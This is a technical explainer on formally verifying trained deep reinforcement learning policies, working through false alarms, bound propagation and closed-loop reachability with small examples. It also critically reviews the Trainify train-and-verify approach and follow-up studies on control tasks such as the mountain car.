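# Verifying deep reinforcement learning systems after training, and how later fixes can break verified properties

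## How a trained policy is verified, and where false alarms come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The agent's policy is the function that maps an observed state to an action. In deep reinforcement learning, that function is a neural network. Engineers have trained such networks to steer robots and to set the rate at which computers send data over the Internet.

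A policy that does well in tests can still fail in a state the tests didn't include. Formal verification methods, which predate deep learning, prove that a system satisfies a precise statement in every case the statement covers, even when there are infinitely many. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from falsification, the search for an input on which the system fails. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist.

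Engineers usually train a policy first and then verify it, an approach called ex post facto verification, or train-then-verify. In 2022, Min Zhang and colleagues raised two objections to it. They argued that verifiers work with approximations and therefore report possible faults that the real system cannot produce. They also argued that when a fault is real, the further training that removes it may unpredictably change other properties of the network. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show both problems, once the basic methods have been explained.

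### Properties of one decision and of the closed loop

A property is a precise statement with two parts: a precondition, which picks out a set of states, and a postcondition, which constrains what the network outputs in every one of those states. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that navigates by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The robot's policy scores three actions (forward, left and right), and the robot takes the one with the highest score. When an obstacle is directly ahead, the precondition is a small box of sensor readings around the expected reading, which allows for noise. The postcondition is that forward does not have the highest score, and it must hold for every reading in the box.

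Users generally give a verifier the property in negated form, by describing the unsafe outputs. The verifier then searches for an input that meets the precondition and produces one of them. Such an input is a counterexample; if none exists, the property holds. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) illustrates this with a toy network that has two inputs and whose output should always exceed 5. The query is for any input that gives an output of 5 or less. The input (0, −1) gives an output of 0, so the property is false. Running the network once on that input confirms this.

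Queries like these check a single decision and don't include the environment, so tools built for image classifiers work on policies without modification. But a deployed policy runs in a closed loop with its environment, where each action affects the next state. Marzari and colleagues call the single-decision check step-wise and the closed-loop check multi-step. They point out that a policy can pass the step-wise check at every moment and still end in a collision, because small errors compound. A typical closed-loop property is that no trajectory from a given set of starting states ever enters a collision state.

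The running example of Amir and colleagues is Aurora, a policy that sets a sender's data rate from statistics about its recent transmissions. The property "when network conditions are excellent, do not lower the rate" concerns one decision, while "if excellent conditions persist, eventually raise the rate" concerns a sequence of decisions with no fixed length. Checking the second property requires a model of how the environment responds. The verifier must also analyze the same neural network many times, which Amir and colleagues liken to verifying a significantly larger network.

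### Searching for a violation

One way to verify a network is to translate it into a set of equations and give them to a constraint solver. Most of the network is easy to translate because it only multiplies values by weights and adds them up. Activation functions are harder. The most common one in verification work, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), is active when its input is positive and returns that input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and returns 0. Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the whole network becomes a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm, quickly finds an input that violates the property or shows that there is none.

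A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, and a naive solver may try them all, calling simplex separately for each, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reduced this work by postponing the choice between active and inactive. Their algorithm lets a candidate solution temporarily violate some ReLU relations, corrects them one by one, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repeated corrections fail. They ran it on 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), each with 300 ReLUs, and found that the search could ignore many of the ReLUs.

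No such trick helps in every case, and Katz and colleagues proved why. Deciding whether a ReLU network violates a property is NP-complete: it is as hard as a large class of search problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on all instances. Their proof translates a standard member of that class, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. In the translation each variable becomes an input with value 0 or 1, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause with literals q1, q2 and q3 becomes

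1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which equals 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the clause values. With n clauses, it can output n only if a satisfying assignment exists, so a verifier that could always settle the question "can the output reach n?" quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly too. Inputs to a network are real numbers, so the construction also has to exclude values strictly between 0 and 1. Two more ReLUs per input can do this: they compute the distance of x from 1/2, and the query requires that distance to be 1/2.

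This is a worst-case result, and actual solvers often do far better. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification tools. One of the contest's benchmarks consists of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four of the thirteen tools solved all 100.

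### Propagating bounds

The main alternative to a search is to pass the entire set of inputs through the network at once. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation, the verifier works layer by layer, computing lower and upper bounds for each neuron from the bounds of the neurons that feed it. The resulting set is an over-approximation, which means it contains every output the network can produce from those inputs and may contain some it cannot. If the set contains no unsafe outputs, the property is proved. Otherwise, this calculation alone does not show whether the network can produce an unsafe output.

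A verification run has three possible outcomes: the verifier proves the property, finds a real violation, or reaches no conclusion because the bounds were too loose or time ran out. False alarms, also called false positives, come from inconclusive results on properties that are in fact true. In a false alarm, the verifier reports a possible violation that the real system cannot produce. The supposed counterexample is spurious because it exists only in the over-approximation.

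A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it proves every true property given enough time. Interval propagation by itself is sound but not complete. Solver search through all ReLU cases is both in principle, but actual software falls somewhat short because the proofs assume exact real numbers while computers round. The competition penalizes wrong answers heavily, deducting 150 points for each and awarding 10 for a right one. In the 2026 main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the solver NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one from the winner, α,β-CROWN.

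### A false alarm worked by hand

Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), y = h1 + h2.

For any x, one of the two neurons outputs 0 and the other outputs |x|, so y = |x|. Suppose x ranges from −1 to 1 and the property to verify is that y is at most 1.5. The property holds, because y never exceeds 1.

Interval propagation cannot prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Since x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1. Adding their upper limits gives a possible y of 2, which is above 1.5, so the result is inconclusive. For y to exceed 1.5, both neurons would have to exceed 0.5, so x would have to be greater than 0.5 and less than −0.5 at the same time. Interval propagation includes this impossible case because it computes each neuron's range separately, without using the fact that both depend on the same x.

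Splitting the input range at 0 restores the lost precision. For x between −1 and 0, h1 is exactly 0 and h2 is at most 1, so y is at most 1. For x between 0 and 1, h2 is exactly 0 and h1 is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two halves cover all inputs, so these two quick calculations prove the property, which a single calculation over the whole range could not do. Some methods use the spurious counterexample to decide where to split.

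A better approximation can also remove the false alarm without any split. Modern tools replace the constant limits with straight lines, one below and one above each ReLU over its input range. Between −1 and 1, the line (x + 1)/2 lies on or above ReLU(x), and the line (1 − x)/2 lies on or above ReLU(−x). Their sum is exactly 1 because x cancels. The lines preserve how each neuron depends on the input, which is the information the intervals lose. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true function accumulate from layer to layer, and false alarms return.

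### A proved property broken by one training step

A different property of the same network is that y is at most 1.05 for x between −1 and 0. Interval propagation proves this immediately, because h1 is 0 on that range and h2 is at most 1.

Suppose the designer wants the network to output 1.2 instead of 1 at x = 1, and fine-tunes it (trains it further). To keep the arithmetic short, only the output layer changes. This layer is y = w1·h1 + w2·h2 + b, where both weights start at 1 and the bias b starts at 0. Training minimises the loss (y − 1.2)²/2 only at x = 1.

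At that point y is 1, so the derivative of the loss with respect to y is −0.2. Gradient descent moves each parameter against this derivative, in proportion to the parameter's influence on y. That influence is h1 = 1 for w1, h2 = 0 for w2, and always 1 for the bias b. One step at a learning rate of 0.5 therefore adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to both w1 and b, and leaves w2 unchanged.

| | w1 | w2 | b | y at x = 1 | y at x = −1 |
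|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After the step | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The step reaches its target exactly, but it makes the proved property false. For negative x the output is now −x + 0.1, which exceeds 1.05 for every x below −0.95. Training used no negative inputs, but it changed the bias, which affects the output for both positive and negative x. If the designer had frozen the bias and trained only w1, the output for negative x would not have changed. In a network of realistic size, most parameters affect the output in many different states, so it is much harder to find a change that affects only the intended ones.

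Whether a property survives an update also depends on its margin. The earlier property, that y is at most 1.5 for x between −1 and 1, still holds after the same step because the new maximum is 1.2. The broken property had a margin of 0.05, and the bias moved by 0.1. The training loss doesn't include either margin, so someone who looked only at the loss would see complete success. The old proof doesn't apply to the updated network because it covered only the network with a bias of 0.

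### How over-approximation grows in the closed loop

To verify a closed loop, one computes its reachable set, which is all the states the loop can enter from given starting states. The calculation takes a set of possible states, finds the set of states possible one step later, and repeats. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) treat a policy as verified when every computed set up to the final time stays clear of the forbidden regions and the last one lies inside the goal. The exact sets take too much computation, so one computes over-approximations, which are larger sets that contain them. If the larger sets meet these conditions, so does the real system, but a failure may be a false alarm, because the states that overlap a forbidden region may be ones the system never enters.

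Another small example shows how quickly the computed sets can become inaccurate. Let the state be a position s between −1 and 1, and let the policy output u = −s/2, which the two neurons from before can compute as −h1/2 + h2/2. The environment adds this action to the position, so the next position is s/2, and each step of the real loop halves the distance from 0.

Suppose the verifier first bounds the action and then adds it to the position. It correctly computes that the action lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but adding an action of up to 0.5 to a position of up to 1 gives a bound of 1.5. The computed set therefore grows by half in a step that actually halves the true set. The next step starts from this enlarged set and enlarges it again. After five steps, the computed set extends to about 7.6 on either side of 0, although the true positions lie within about 0.03 of 0.

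No bound on the network was loose here. The error arises because the calculation combines the position 1 with an action that the policy takes only at −1. Everett and colleagues criticise earlier methods for exactly this assumption, that the controller might apply its extreme outputs in every state. Their own method keeps the action as a linear function of the state. In the example, for positions between −a and a, one can use the lines h1 ≥ s and h2 ≤ (a − s)/2. The next position is then at most

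s − s/2 + (a − s)/4 = (s + a)/4,

which is never more than a/2, the exact answer.

With real networks, the lines leave some slack, and more when the set of states is wide, so excess width at one step produces more excess at the next. Everett and colleagues counter this by partitioning the starting set into smaller cells. With partitioning, their bounds were five times less conservative than the previous best method's and took 150 times less computation. Marzari and colleagues, who use this work to represent closed-loop analysis, still describe it as growing more conservative with the time horizon.

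A verifier can bound the loop one step at a time, or chain T copies of it into one large computation and bound that once. The chained version retains the links between early and late states, but it is larger and takes more computation. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes this as a tradeoff between computation and tightness, and uses single steps. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) gives a sense of the computation and error involved. It works backward to find the states from which a policy would enter a given region. The basic algorithm took 1.35 seconds, and its final set overshot the true one by about 22 times the true area. A refined algorithm with additional constraints and partitioning removed 88% of that error but took two and a half times the computation. The remaining error was still more than twice the true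 area.

Verifying closed loops can also give inconclusive answers for a reason unrelated to bounds on the network. A verifier can check the first k steps from the system's starting states, but this proves nothing about later steps. To cover those, Amir and colleagues use k-induction, in which the verifier searches for a sequence of k steps that ends in a bad state and may begin in any state. If no such sequence exists, the property always holds. If one exists but does not begin in a starting state, the system may never reach the state where it begins, so the result is inconclusive. The remedy is to increase k, but each additional step adds another copy of the network to the query.

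### What splitting costs, and which tools scale

With enough computation, splitting the input region would remove most false alarms. But cutting each of d input dimensions in half produces 2ᵈ boxes, and cutting each of six dimensions into ten pieces produces a million. In a closed loop, the verifier may have to bound the network on every box at every time step. Practical tools therefore use branch and bound, which bounds a region and divides it further only if the bounds don't settle the question. A tool can also split on whether a ReLU is active or inactive instead of splitting the input range, which helps when there are many inputs and few undecided ReLUs. Marzari and colleagues note that either way the number of verifier calls is exponential in the worst case, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

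The 2026 competition allows a fairly direct estimate of how much splitting helps. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately plain baseline that searches for a counterexample, then applies linear bounds without any splitting, and returns no answer if the bounds are too loose. On the ACAS Xu networks, it proved 54 properties. The three best tools proved 139 and found real counterexamples for the other 47, which settled every property. A verifier that does not split could therefore raise false alarms on well over half of the true properties. On a benchmark named cersyve, which tests whether learned safety certificates hold for standard control tasks, the baseline proved none of the six true properties, while three other tools proved all six.

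α,β-CROWN won the competition with linear bounds, branch and bound, and heavy use of graphics processors. Close behind came Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The gap between these two and the rest is widest on a benchmark about the stability of a learned controller for a simulated quadrotor. Both settled all 80 queries, 68 of them with a proof. No other tool proved a single one.

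Those control networks are tiny by current standards, with at most a few thousand parameters. On hardware from the same period, α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so size is evidently not the only obstacle. The classifier's properties concern small changes to particular pictures, some of them to a single pixel. A safety certificate for a controller must hold over the entire bounded state space, and the bounds get looser as the input set gets wider.

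Marzari and colleagues compared verification tools on reinforcement learning policies and found a similar pattern. They tested single decisions under noisy sensor readings in four tasks: aircraft collision avoidance, aircraft formation flying (Dubins rejoin), and the CartPole and LunarLander simulations. Many tools performed about equally on the familiar aircraft networks. On the other policies, methods based on bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of properties grew, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl scaled best. They still recommend solvers for debugging, because a solver returns a concrete state in which the policy fails.

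They found the sharpest contrast between exact and approximate methods when they asked in which states a policy fails, which is a harder question than whether it can fail at all. An exact answer describes the complete set of unsafe inputs. Computing it is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a problem like 3-SAT. For VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance network, the exact method took 6,352 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters. Three approximate methods found about 90% of the unsafe region in under 13 seconds. The table gives the share of the unsafe region each method found and the time it took.

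| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8%, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| CartPole | 75.5%, 32 s | 76.5%, 2 s | 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | 75.1%, 85 s | 76.5%, 12 s | 75.6%, 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 78.7%, 656 s | 85.0%, 260 s | 90.1%, 66 s |

PREMAP had no error in the regions it reported. The other two rely partly on sampling, give only probabilistic guarantees, and had errors of up to 0.5%. Such a map is useful for deciding where a policy needs more training or where a backup controller should take over. States outside the map may still be unsafe, since it misses between a tenth and a quarter of the unsafe region. The comparison has no exact results for the other three tasks, and Marzari and colleagues report that exact methods break such regions into so many fragments that the computer runs out of memory.

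Closed-loop verification is much less developed. The survey could not rank tools for it because no standard benchmarks exist, and most methods assume that the environment's dynamics are known or closely approximated, which is rarely true outside a simulator. Transformers are difficult to verify because attention, unlike a ReLU, is not piecewise linear. Policies with memory can cause false alarms similar to those above. Such a policy keeps a hidden state that summarises its past observations, and only some hidden states can result from a real history. Existing methods cannot distinguish these from the impossible ones, so they include both, and a counterexample may depend on a hidden state that the agent could never reach.

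## Six control tasks: the case against verifying only after training

Zhang's group published its critique of verifying only after training together with an alternative, a tool called Trainify that alternates between training a policy and verifying it. The group tried Trainify on six simulated control tasks, such as driving a car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. Each task has only two to four state variables, so a reader can follow parts of the method by hand.

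### The objections and the evidence behind them

In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues object to verifying a system only after training because of false alarms, side effects, and the time and money designers lose when they discover a fault that late. They add that no evidence shows that repeated rounds of training and verification make a system more reliable.

*Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Zhang's summary of an invited talk from the same year, leaves out the cost. It adds that designers make little use of verification results to improve their systems because further training is so unpredictable.

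Jin and colleagues do not quantify the drawbacks of discovering problems late. Taken literally, their criticism of repeated rounds would also apply to Trainify, which works in such rounds.

Both texts cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) for the claim about unpredictable effects. Henderson and colleagues studied why results in deep reinforcement learning are hard to reproduce. They trained policies for simulated robots with four standard algorithms and varied the network's size, its activation function, the scale of the rewards, the random seed and the software implementation. They then compared the total reward, or return, that the policies collected.

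On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the algorithm PPO reached an average return of 2,201 with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300. Three implementations of another algorithm, TRPO, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 with the same architecture. Henderson and colleagues also ran TRPO ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed significantly.

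None of these experiments checked a formal property, and each trained new networks from scratch instead of changing a finished one. They make the claim plausible by showing that small choices can have large effects on training, but they don't measure what fine-tuning does to a property that already holds. The closest result, reported in a footnote, is that PPO's updates changed the policy about 34 times as much with the large network as with the small one. Experiments on Atari-playing agents have since measured the effect of single updates more directly. The two-neuron network above proves that a side effect can happen, but the results from Henderson and colleagues don't show how often one breaks a property of a realistic policy.

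### How Trainify works

Trainify makes a policy coarser so that it becomes easier to verify. Jin and colleagues explain the method with the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car in a valley must reach the top of the hill on its right. The state is the car's position p, between −1.2 and 0.6, and its velocity v, between −0.07 and 0.07. The hilltop is at position 0.45. Each step loses one point of reward, so a policy scores better the sooner the car reaches the top.

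Trainify first cuts the range of each variable into intervals, which divides the state space into boxes. It treats each box as a single state, called an abstract state. With intervals of 0.2 for position and 0.02 for velocity, 63 boxes cover the whole space.

The network then receives the bounds of the box instead of the exact state. For the mountain car, it has four inputs (the lower and upper bounds of position and velocity), while an ordinary policy has two. At each training step, the program looks up the box that contains the car, and the network computes an action from that box's bounds. The environment applies the action to the car's exact state. The rest of the training algorithm stays the same, so Trainify works with standard methods such as DQN, for tasks with a few discrete actions, and DDPG, for tasks with continuous actions.

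Since the network never receives the exact state, every state in a box gets the same action. A verifier can find that action by running the network once, without bounding its output over a region, so verification no longer depends on the network's size or activation functions.

The verifier still has to work out where the car can go from each box. For the mountain car, the dynamics are

next p = p + v

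next v = v + a − 0.0025 cos(3p),

where a is the action and the last term is the pull of gravity along the slope. Take the box with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, and suppose the network's action there is 0.001, a push to the right. The next position lies between 0 and 0.22. For the velocity, cos(3p) falls from 1 at position 0 to about 0.825 at position 0.2. The lowest next velocity is therefore 0 + 0.001 − 0.0025 = −0.0015, and the highest is 0.02 + 0.001 − 0.0025 × 0.825, or about 0.0189.

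Jin and colleagues print a different velocity interval for this step, from −0.0035 to 0.0165. Using an action of −0.001 and fixing the cosine at 1 gives those numbers. The printed interval leaves out velocities that the car can reach, such as 0.0185, the next velocity from position 0 and velocity 0.02. This mistake in a worked example doesn't show that the software makes it too, but if it does, the verifier could be unsound because it might ignore boxes that the car can enter.

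The rectangle of possible next states usually overlaps several boxes, and Trainify treats all of them as successors. In this example, if the neighbouring boxes are the same size, the four successors are the original box, the one to its right, and the two below them, where the velocity is negative. Starting from the initial box, Trainify repeats the calculation for every box it reaches until no new ones appear. The result is a finite transition system, a graph whose nodes are boxes and whose arrows are possible moves.

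Verification uses a model checker, a program that decides whether a property holds on every path through such a graph. Jin and colleagues write the properties in ACTL, a logic for statements about all paths. For example, AF(p > 0.45) means that on every path the car eventually passes position 0.45. Every real trajectory follows some path through the boxes, so a property that holds on all paths also holds for the real car. For larger problems they can merge boxes that differ only in variables the property doesn't mention. A proof on the merged graph is still valid, but merging may add more paths that the real system can't follow.

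If a property fails, the model checker returns the boxes where it fails. Trainify splits them and resumes training on the finer grid. To limit the number of new boxes, it halves only the ranges of variables that occur in the property. For example, if AF(p > 0.45) fails in the box above, the two new boxes have positions from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2, both with the old velocity range. After training, Trainify rebuilds the graph and checks all the properties again, stopping only when they all pass.

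This procedure adapts counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), an established model-checking technique. CEGAR ordinarily refines the abstraction while the system under analysis stays fixed, but in Trainify the policy changes too, because each refinement leads to more training.

### Sixteen checks on six tasks

Besides the mountain car, the tasks are keeping a pendulum upright, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), steering two small nonlinear systems called B1 and B2 into a target region, and stabilising a cart on a spring (Tora). Jin and colleagues used one or two network sizes per task and defined nine properties, for a total of 16 checks. For comparison, they trained policies conventionally with the same settings and verified them with Verisig 2.0, a tool that over-approximates the set of states the closed-loop system can reach. They also simulated every policy and counted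 violations.

All 16 checks passed for the policies from Trainify, and simulation found no violations. The table shows the results for conventional training.

| Task | Property | Checks | Verisig 2.0 | Violations in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Eventually reaches the hilltop | 2 | Proved | 0 |
| Mountain car | Velocity above 0.02 near position 0.2 | 2 | Not supported | 0 |
| Pendulum | Stays within 90° of upright | 1 | Not supported | 0 |
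| CartPole | Cart and pole stay in range for n steps | 1 | Not supported | 12 |
| B1 | Eventually reaches the target | 2 | Proved | 0 |
| B1 | Always stays in the safe region | 2 | Proved | 0 |
| B2 | Eventually reaches the target | 2 | Inconclusive | 27 and 23 |
| B2 | Stays in the safe region until it reaches the target | 2 | Not supported | 0 |
| Tora | Stays in range for n steps | 2 | Proved | 0 |

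Verisig proved eight of the 16 properties. It could not handle six of the other eight at all, so those six are not false alarms. The pendulum and CartPole networks use ReLUs, which Verisig 2.0 does not support. The mountain car and B2 networks use other activation functions, so the obstacle there was probably the form of the property.

Only the two B2 checks were inconclusive. Jin and colleagues suggest that over-approximation may have extended Verisig's computed region beyond the target. But the policies also missed the target in simulation, with 27 violations for one network and 23 for the other. A run of limited length cannot refute "eventually", though Jin and colleagues accept these runs as counterexamples. If they are right, the property was false and no verifier, however precise, could have proved it. The experiment therefore does not demonstrate any false alarms, which were the first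 objection to verifying after training.

The comparison also changes both how the policies choose actions and which tool verifies them. Trainify cannot verify a conventional policy, because such a policy may take different actions within one box, and Jin and colleagues did not run Verisig on Trainify's policies. The score of 16 to 8 therefore does not show how much of the difference comes from the boxes and how much from verifying during training.

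The experiment also may not have tested whether training to fix one property breaks another, because each property seems to have had its own Trainify run. Where a task has two properties, the average training time under Trainify differs between them (306 and 302 seconds for the smaller mountain car network, 52 and 43 for the smaller B1 network), while under conventional training it is the same for both.

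### Boxes without the training loop

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) offer better evidence that over-approximating the network causes problems in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*. Their group overlaps with Trainify's and includes Zhang. They tested a two-variable system with Polar, a verifier that replaces both the network and the dynamics with polynomials plus error intervals. By the third time step, the error interval was ±0.98 for the network and ±0.17 for the dynamics. One step later, the intervals were ±4.47 and ±0.46, and the computed region extended far beyond the states that appeared in 1,000 simulated runs.

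Their own tool, BBReach, uses the same kind of boxes as Trainify. It finds which boxes the current reachable set overlaps, queries the network for one action per box, and over-approximates only the dynamics. To keep the number of regions from growing too quickly, it merges neighbouring ones, such as the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. It can also divide the starting set and process the parts in parallel.

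BBReach verifies the policy after training, though the designer has to choose the boxes beforehand. The gain in precision comes from the boxes, so people who verify only after training can get it too. This weakens the argument that false alarms are a reason to verify during training.

### Time and reward

The boxes also make verification time less dependent on the network's size. For the mountain car's hilltop property, Trainify's average verification time per round rose only from 26.8 to 29.1 seconds when the two hidden layers grew from 16 to 200 neurons each, while Verisig's time on the conventional policies rose from 45.5 to 3,709 seconds. On Tora, increasing the layers from 100 to 200 neurons raised Trainify's time from 1,132 to 1,242 seconds and Verisig's from 1,271 to 6,829.

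Verisig was faster on some small problems. It verified the smaller B1 network in 4.6 seconds, while Trainify needed 89 seconds for one of the same properties. Trainify's CartPole check took 3,266 seconds per round, although the network had only three layers of 64 neurons, because even a small network can produce a large graph.

Training took somewhat longer per round in most cases, partly because the program has to look up a box at every step. The average round took 306 seconds instead of 297 for the smaller mountain car network, but 495 instead of 239 for the larger Tora network. Jin and colleagues do not report the number of rounds, so we don't know the total time, which we would need to judge the objection about late discovery.

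The boxes did little to reduce reward. Over 100 episodes, Trainify's average reward was higher than conventional training's in four of ten comparisons, equal in four and lower in two. Both lower averages were on B2, where Trainify scored −29 and −27 and conventional training scored −26 and −24. These were the comparisons in which the conventional policies missed the target, so the policies with the higher reward violated the property.

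Jin and colleagues also added random noise to the observed states. Within a moderate range of noise, reward fell more slowly under Trainify, because a slightly wrong observation often lies in the same box as the true state and leads to the same action. Larger boxes increase this protection but force the policy to treat more states alike. Zhang presents box size as a way to balance robustness against performance.

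### False alarms and side effects in Trainify

False alarms can occur even without approximating the network. In the mountain car step above, the box was one of its own successors, so the graph contains a path on which the car stays in that box forever and never reaches the hilltop. If the car can reach this box, the model checker will report that AF(p > 0.45) fails.

The counterexample is spurious because a real car cannot stay in the box. Gravity is stronger than the push of 0.001 throughout the box, so the car loses at least 0.00106 of velocity at every step. It enters with a velocity of at most 0.02, so within 19 steps it has either left the box to the right or started to roll back.

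Trainify's rule would halve this box in position, because position is the only variable in the property. Halving does not help as long as the action stays the same, because each half is again its own successor. Velocity intervals narrower than 0.001 would remove the loop, since the car would then leave its box in a single step. Whether refinement can remove a false alarm therefore depends partly on the designer's initial grid.

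Jin and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples may be spurious. To check one, they would have to know which exact starting state leads to the bad box, and the abstraction does not preserve that information. Trainify therefore refines every reported box without checking whether the failure is real. They accept the extra rounds of training and verification, and argue that the finer boxes also improve the policy's performance.

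The objection about side effects also applies to Trainify. It assigns one action to all the states in a box, but it uses the same network weights for every box. Training that corrects the action in one box can therefore change the action in another, just as changing a shared bias did in the two-neuron example. A lookup table with a separate entry for each box would avoid this problem.

The user is protected by the final check of every property on the final network, not by successful proofs from earlier rounds. Anyone who trains conventionally can also verify every property again after each change. Trainify's advantage is that its checks can take less computation and need no bounds on the network. Repeating the checks does not ensure that the rounds ever end, since each round may break something that worked before. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) notes the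 same weakness in methods that repair networks by fine-tuning, and proposes explicit constraints for controllers built on abstract states.

Trainify has two further requirements. The designer must know the equations of motion, because the method uses them to compute successor states, and both the policy and the environment must be deterministic. Trainify therefore does not apply to a robot on an unfamiliar surface or a network link with changing traffic.

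The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does when a verifier splits every input dimension. Selective splitting slows this growth but cannot make the starting grid small. Zhang lists high-dimensional systems as an open problem because the number of states can explode during both training and verification.

### A retest with mixed results

In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) also verify during training, but without the boxes. Their tool, Reintrainer, trains ordinary networks and uses the verifier's results to change the reward.

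One of their mountain car properties covers positions from −0.6 to −0.4 and velocities from 0.03 to 0.07. In this region, the car is moving quickly to the right at the bottom of the valley and should not accelerate to the left. The penalty for doing so is larger near the middle of the region than near the edge. Reintrainer also measures how far the network as a whole is from satisfying a property. Suppose the output should exceed 0 for every positive input. By calling the verifier repeatedly with different limits, the tool might find that it can only prove the output stays above −5. If it can prove a limit of −2 after a later round, training is making progress. The tool can scale the penalties by the remaining gap.

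Yang and colleagues tested six properties on the same six tasks, with two networks for Tora, for seven checks in total. Reintrainer's final policies passed all seven. The researchers also trained policies with Trainify and with conventional algorithms, and ran the same checks on them. Both sets of policies passed on the pendulum, B1 and B2 but failed on the mountain car, CartPole and both Tora networks.

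Yang and colleagues attribute Trainify's failures to its method, which subdivides boxes but has no mechanism to discourage unsafe actions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Trainify is supposed to stop only when every property passes. A finished policy should therefore also pass a second check of the same property. Either the runs ended before the properties passed, or the two checks tested different things.

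The second possibility is realistic. The mountain car and CartPole properties were new. Yang and colleagues also report that Trainify's code uses hand-written conditions instead of reading ACTL formulas. If so, the assurance depends on someone translating each property correctly. The Tora result is especially hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues had proved that the system stays in range for a limited number of steps, under both kinds of training. Yang and colleagues print their version with both limits of each range equal to 1.50, presumably because a minus sign is missing. They recorded no violations on Tora during training with any method.

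Their work includes an example of a translation error. The team behind whiRL, an earlier tool, had reported proving that the congestion controller Aurora would not indefinitely maintain or raise its sending rate while it was losing many packets. Yang and colleagues' verifier found the property false, and the whiRL team confirmed that its result was a mistake, which Yang and colleagues trace to an incorrect encoding of the property. Rechecking the same encoding after every update would not have revealed the error.

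The retest also shows how much results vary between training runs. Jin and colleagues trained a policy conventionally on B2, and it missed the target. Yang and colleagues also trained one conventionally, with the same network size and the Trainify paper's training settings, and theirs provably reaches the target. On the pendulum, Trainify's average reward was −131 in the original paper and −329 in the retest, though the retest used a different network.

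Yang and colleagues do report total training times, which bear on the objection about cost.

| Task | Conventional | Trainify | Reintrainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 197 s | 443 s | 878 s |
| CartPole | 60 s | 153 s | 192 s |
| Pendulum | 150 s | 5,923 s | 809 s |
| B1 | 80 s | 304 s | 84 s |
| B2 | 54 s | 25 s | 140 s |
| Tora, larger network | 48 s | 797 s | 751 s |

Verifying during training was usually much slower than conventional training alone. Designers spend the extra time on every policy, including those that would have satisfied their properties anyway, as on the pendulum, B1 and B2. Whether this saves money overall depends on how often conventional training fails and how much a late repair costs, which neither group measured.

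The number of training steps may matter more than computing time if each step runs on a physical machine. On the mountain car task, Reintrainer needed about 100,000 steps in the environment, compared with 630,000 for Trainify and 120,000 for conventional training.

### Verifiers in training, and abstraction after it

Designers can also use a verifier during training without restricting the policy to one action per box. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the verifier that won the 2026 competition, describes two ways to do this for controllers. In one, the designer searches for counterexamples and adds them to the training data. In the other, called certified training, the loss function includes the verifier's bounds, so that training also favours networks that are easy to verify. The tutorial combines the two and also splits regions during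 training, replacing each one in the training data with its smaller parts.

By contrast, *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) verifies policies after training. It extends policy predicate abstraction, which groups all states that satisfy the same conditions, such as x + y ≤ 1, into one abstract state. The verifier starts with a single condition that separates unsafe states from the rest. It then uses a solver to find which moves between abstract states the policy can make. If no path leads to an unsafe state, the policy is safe.

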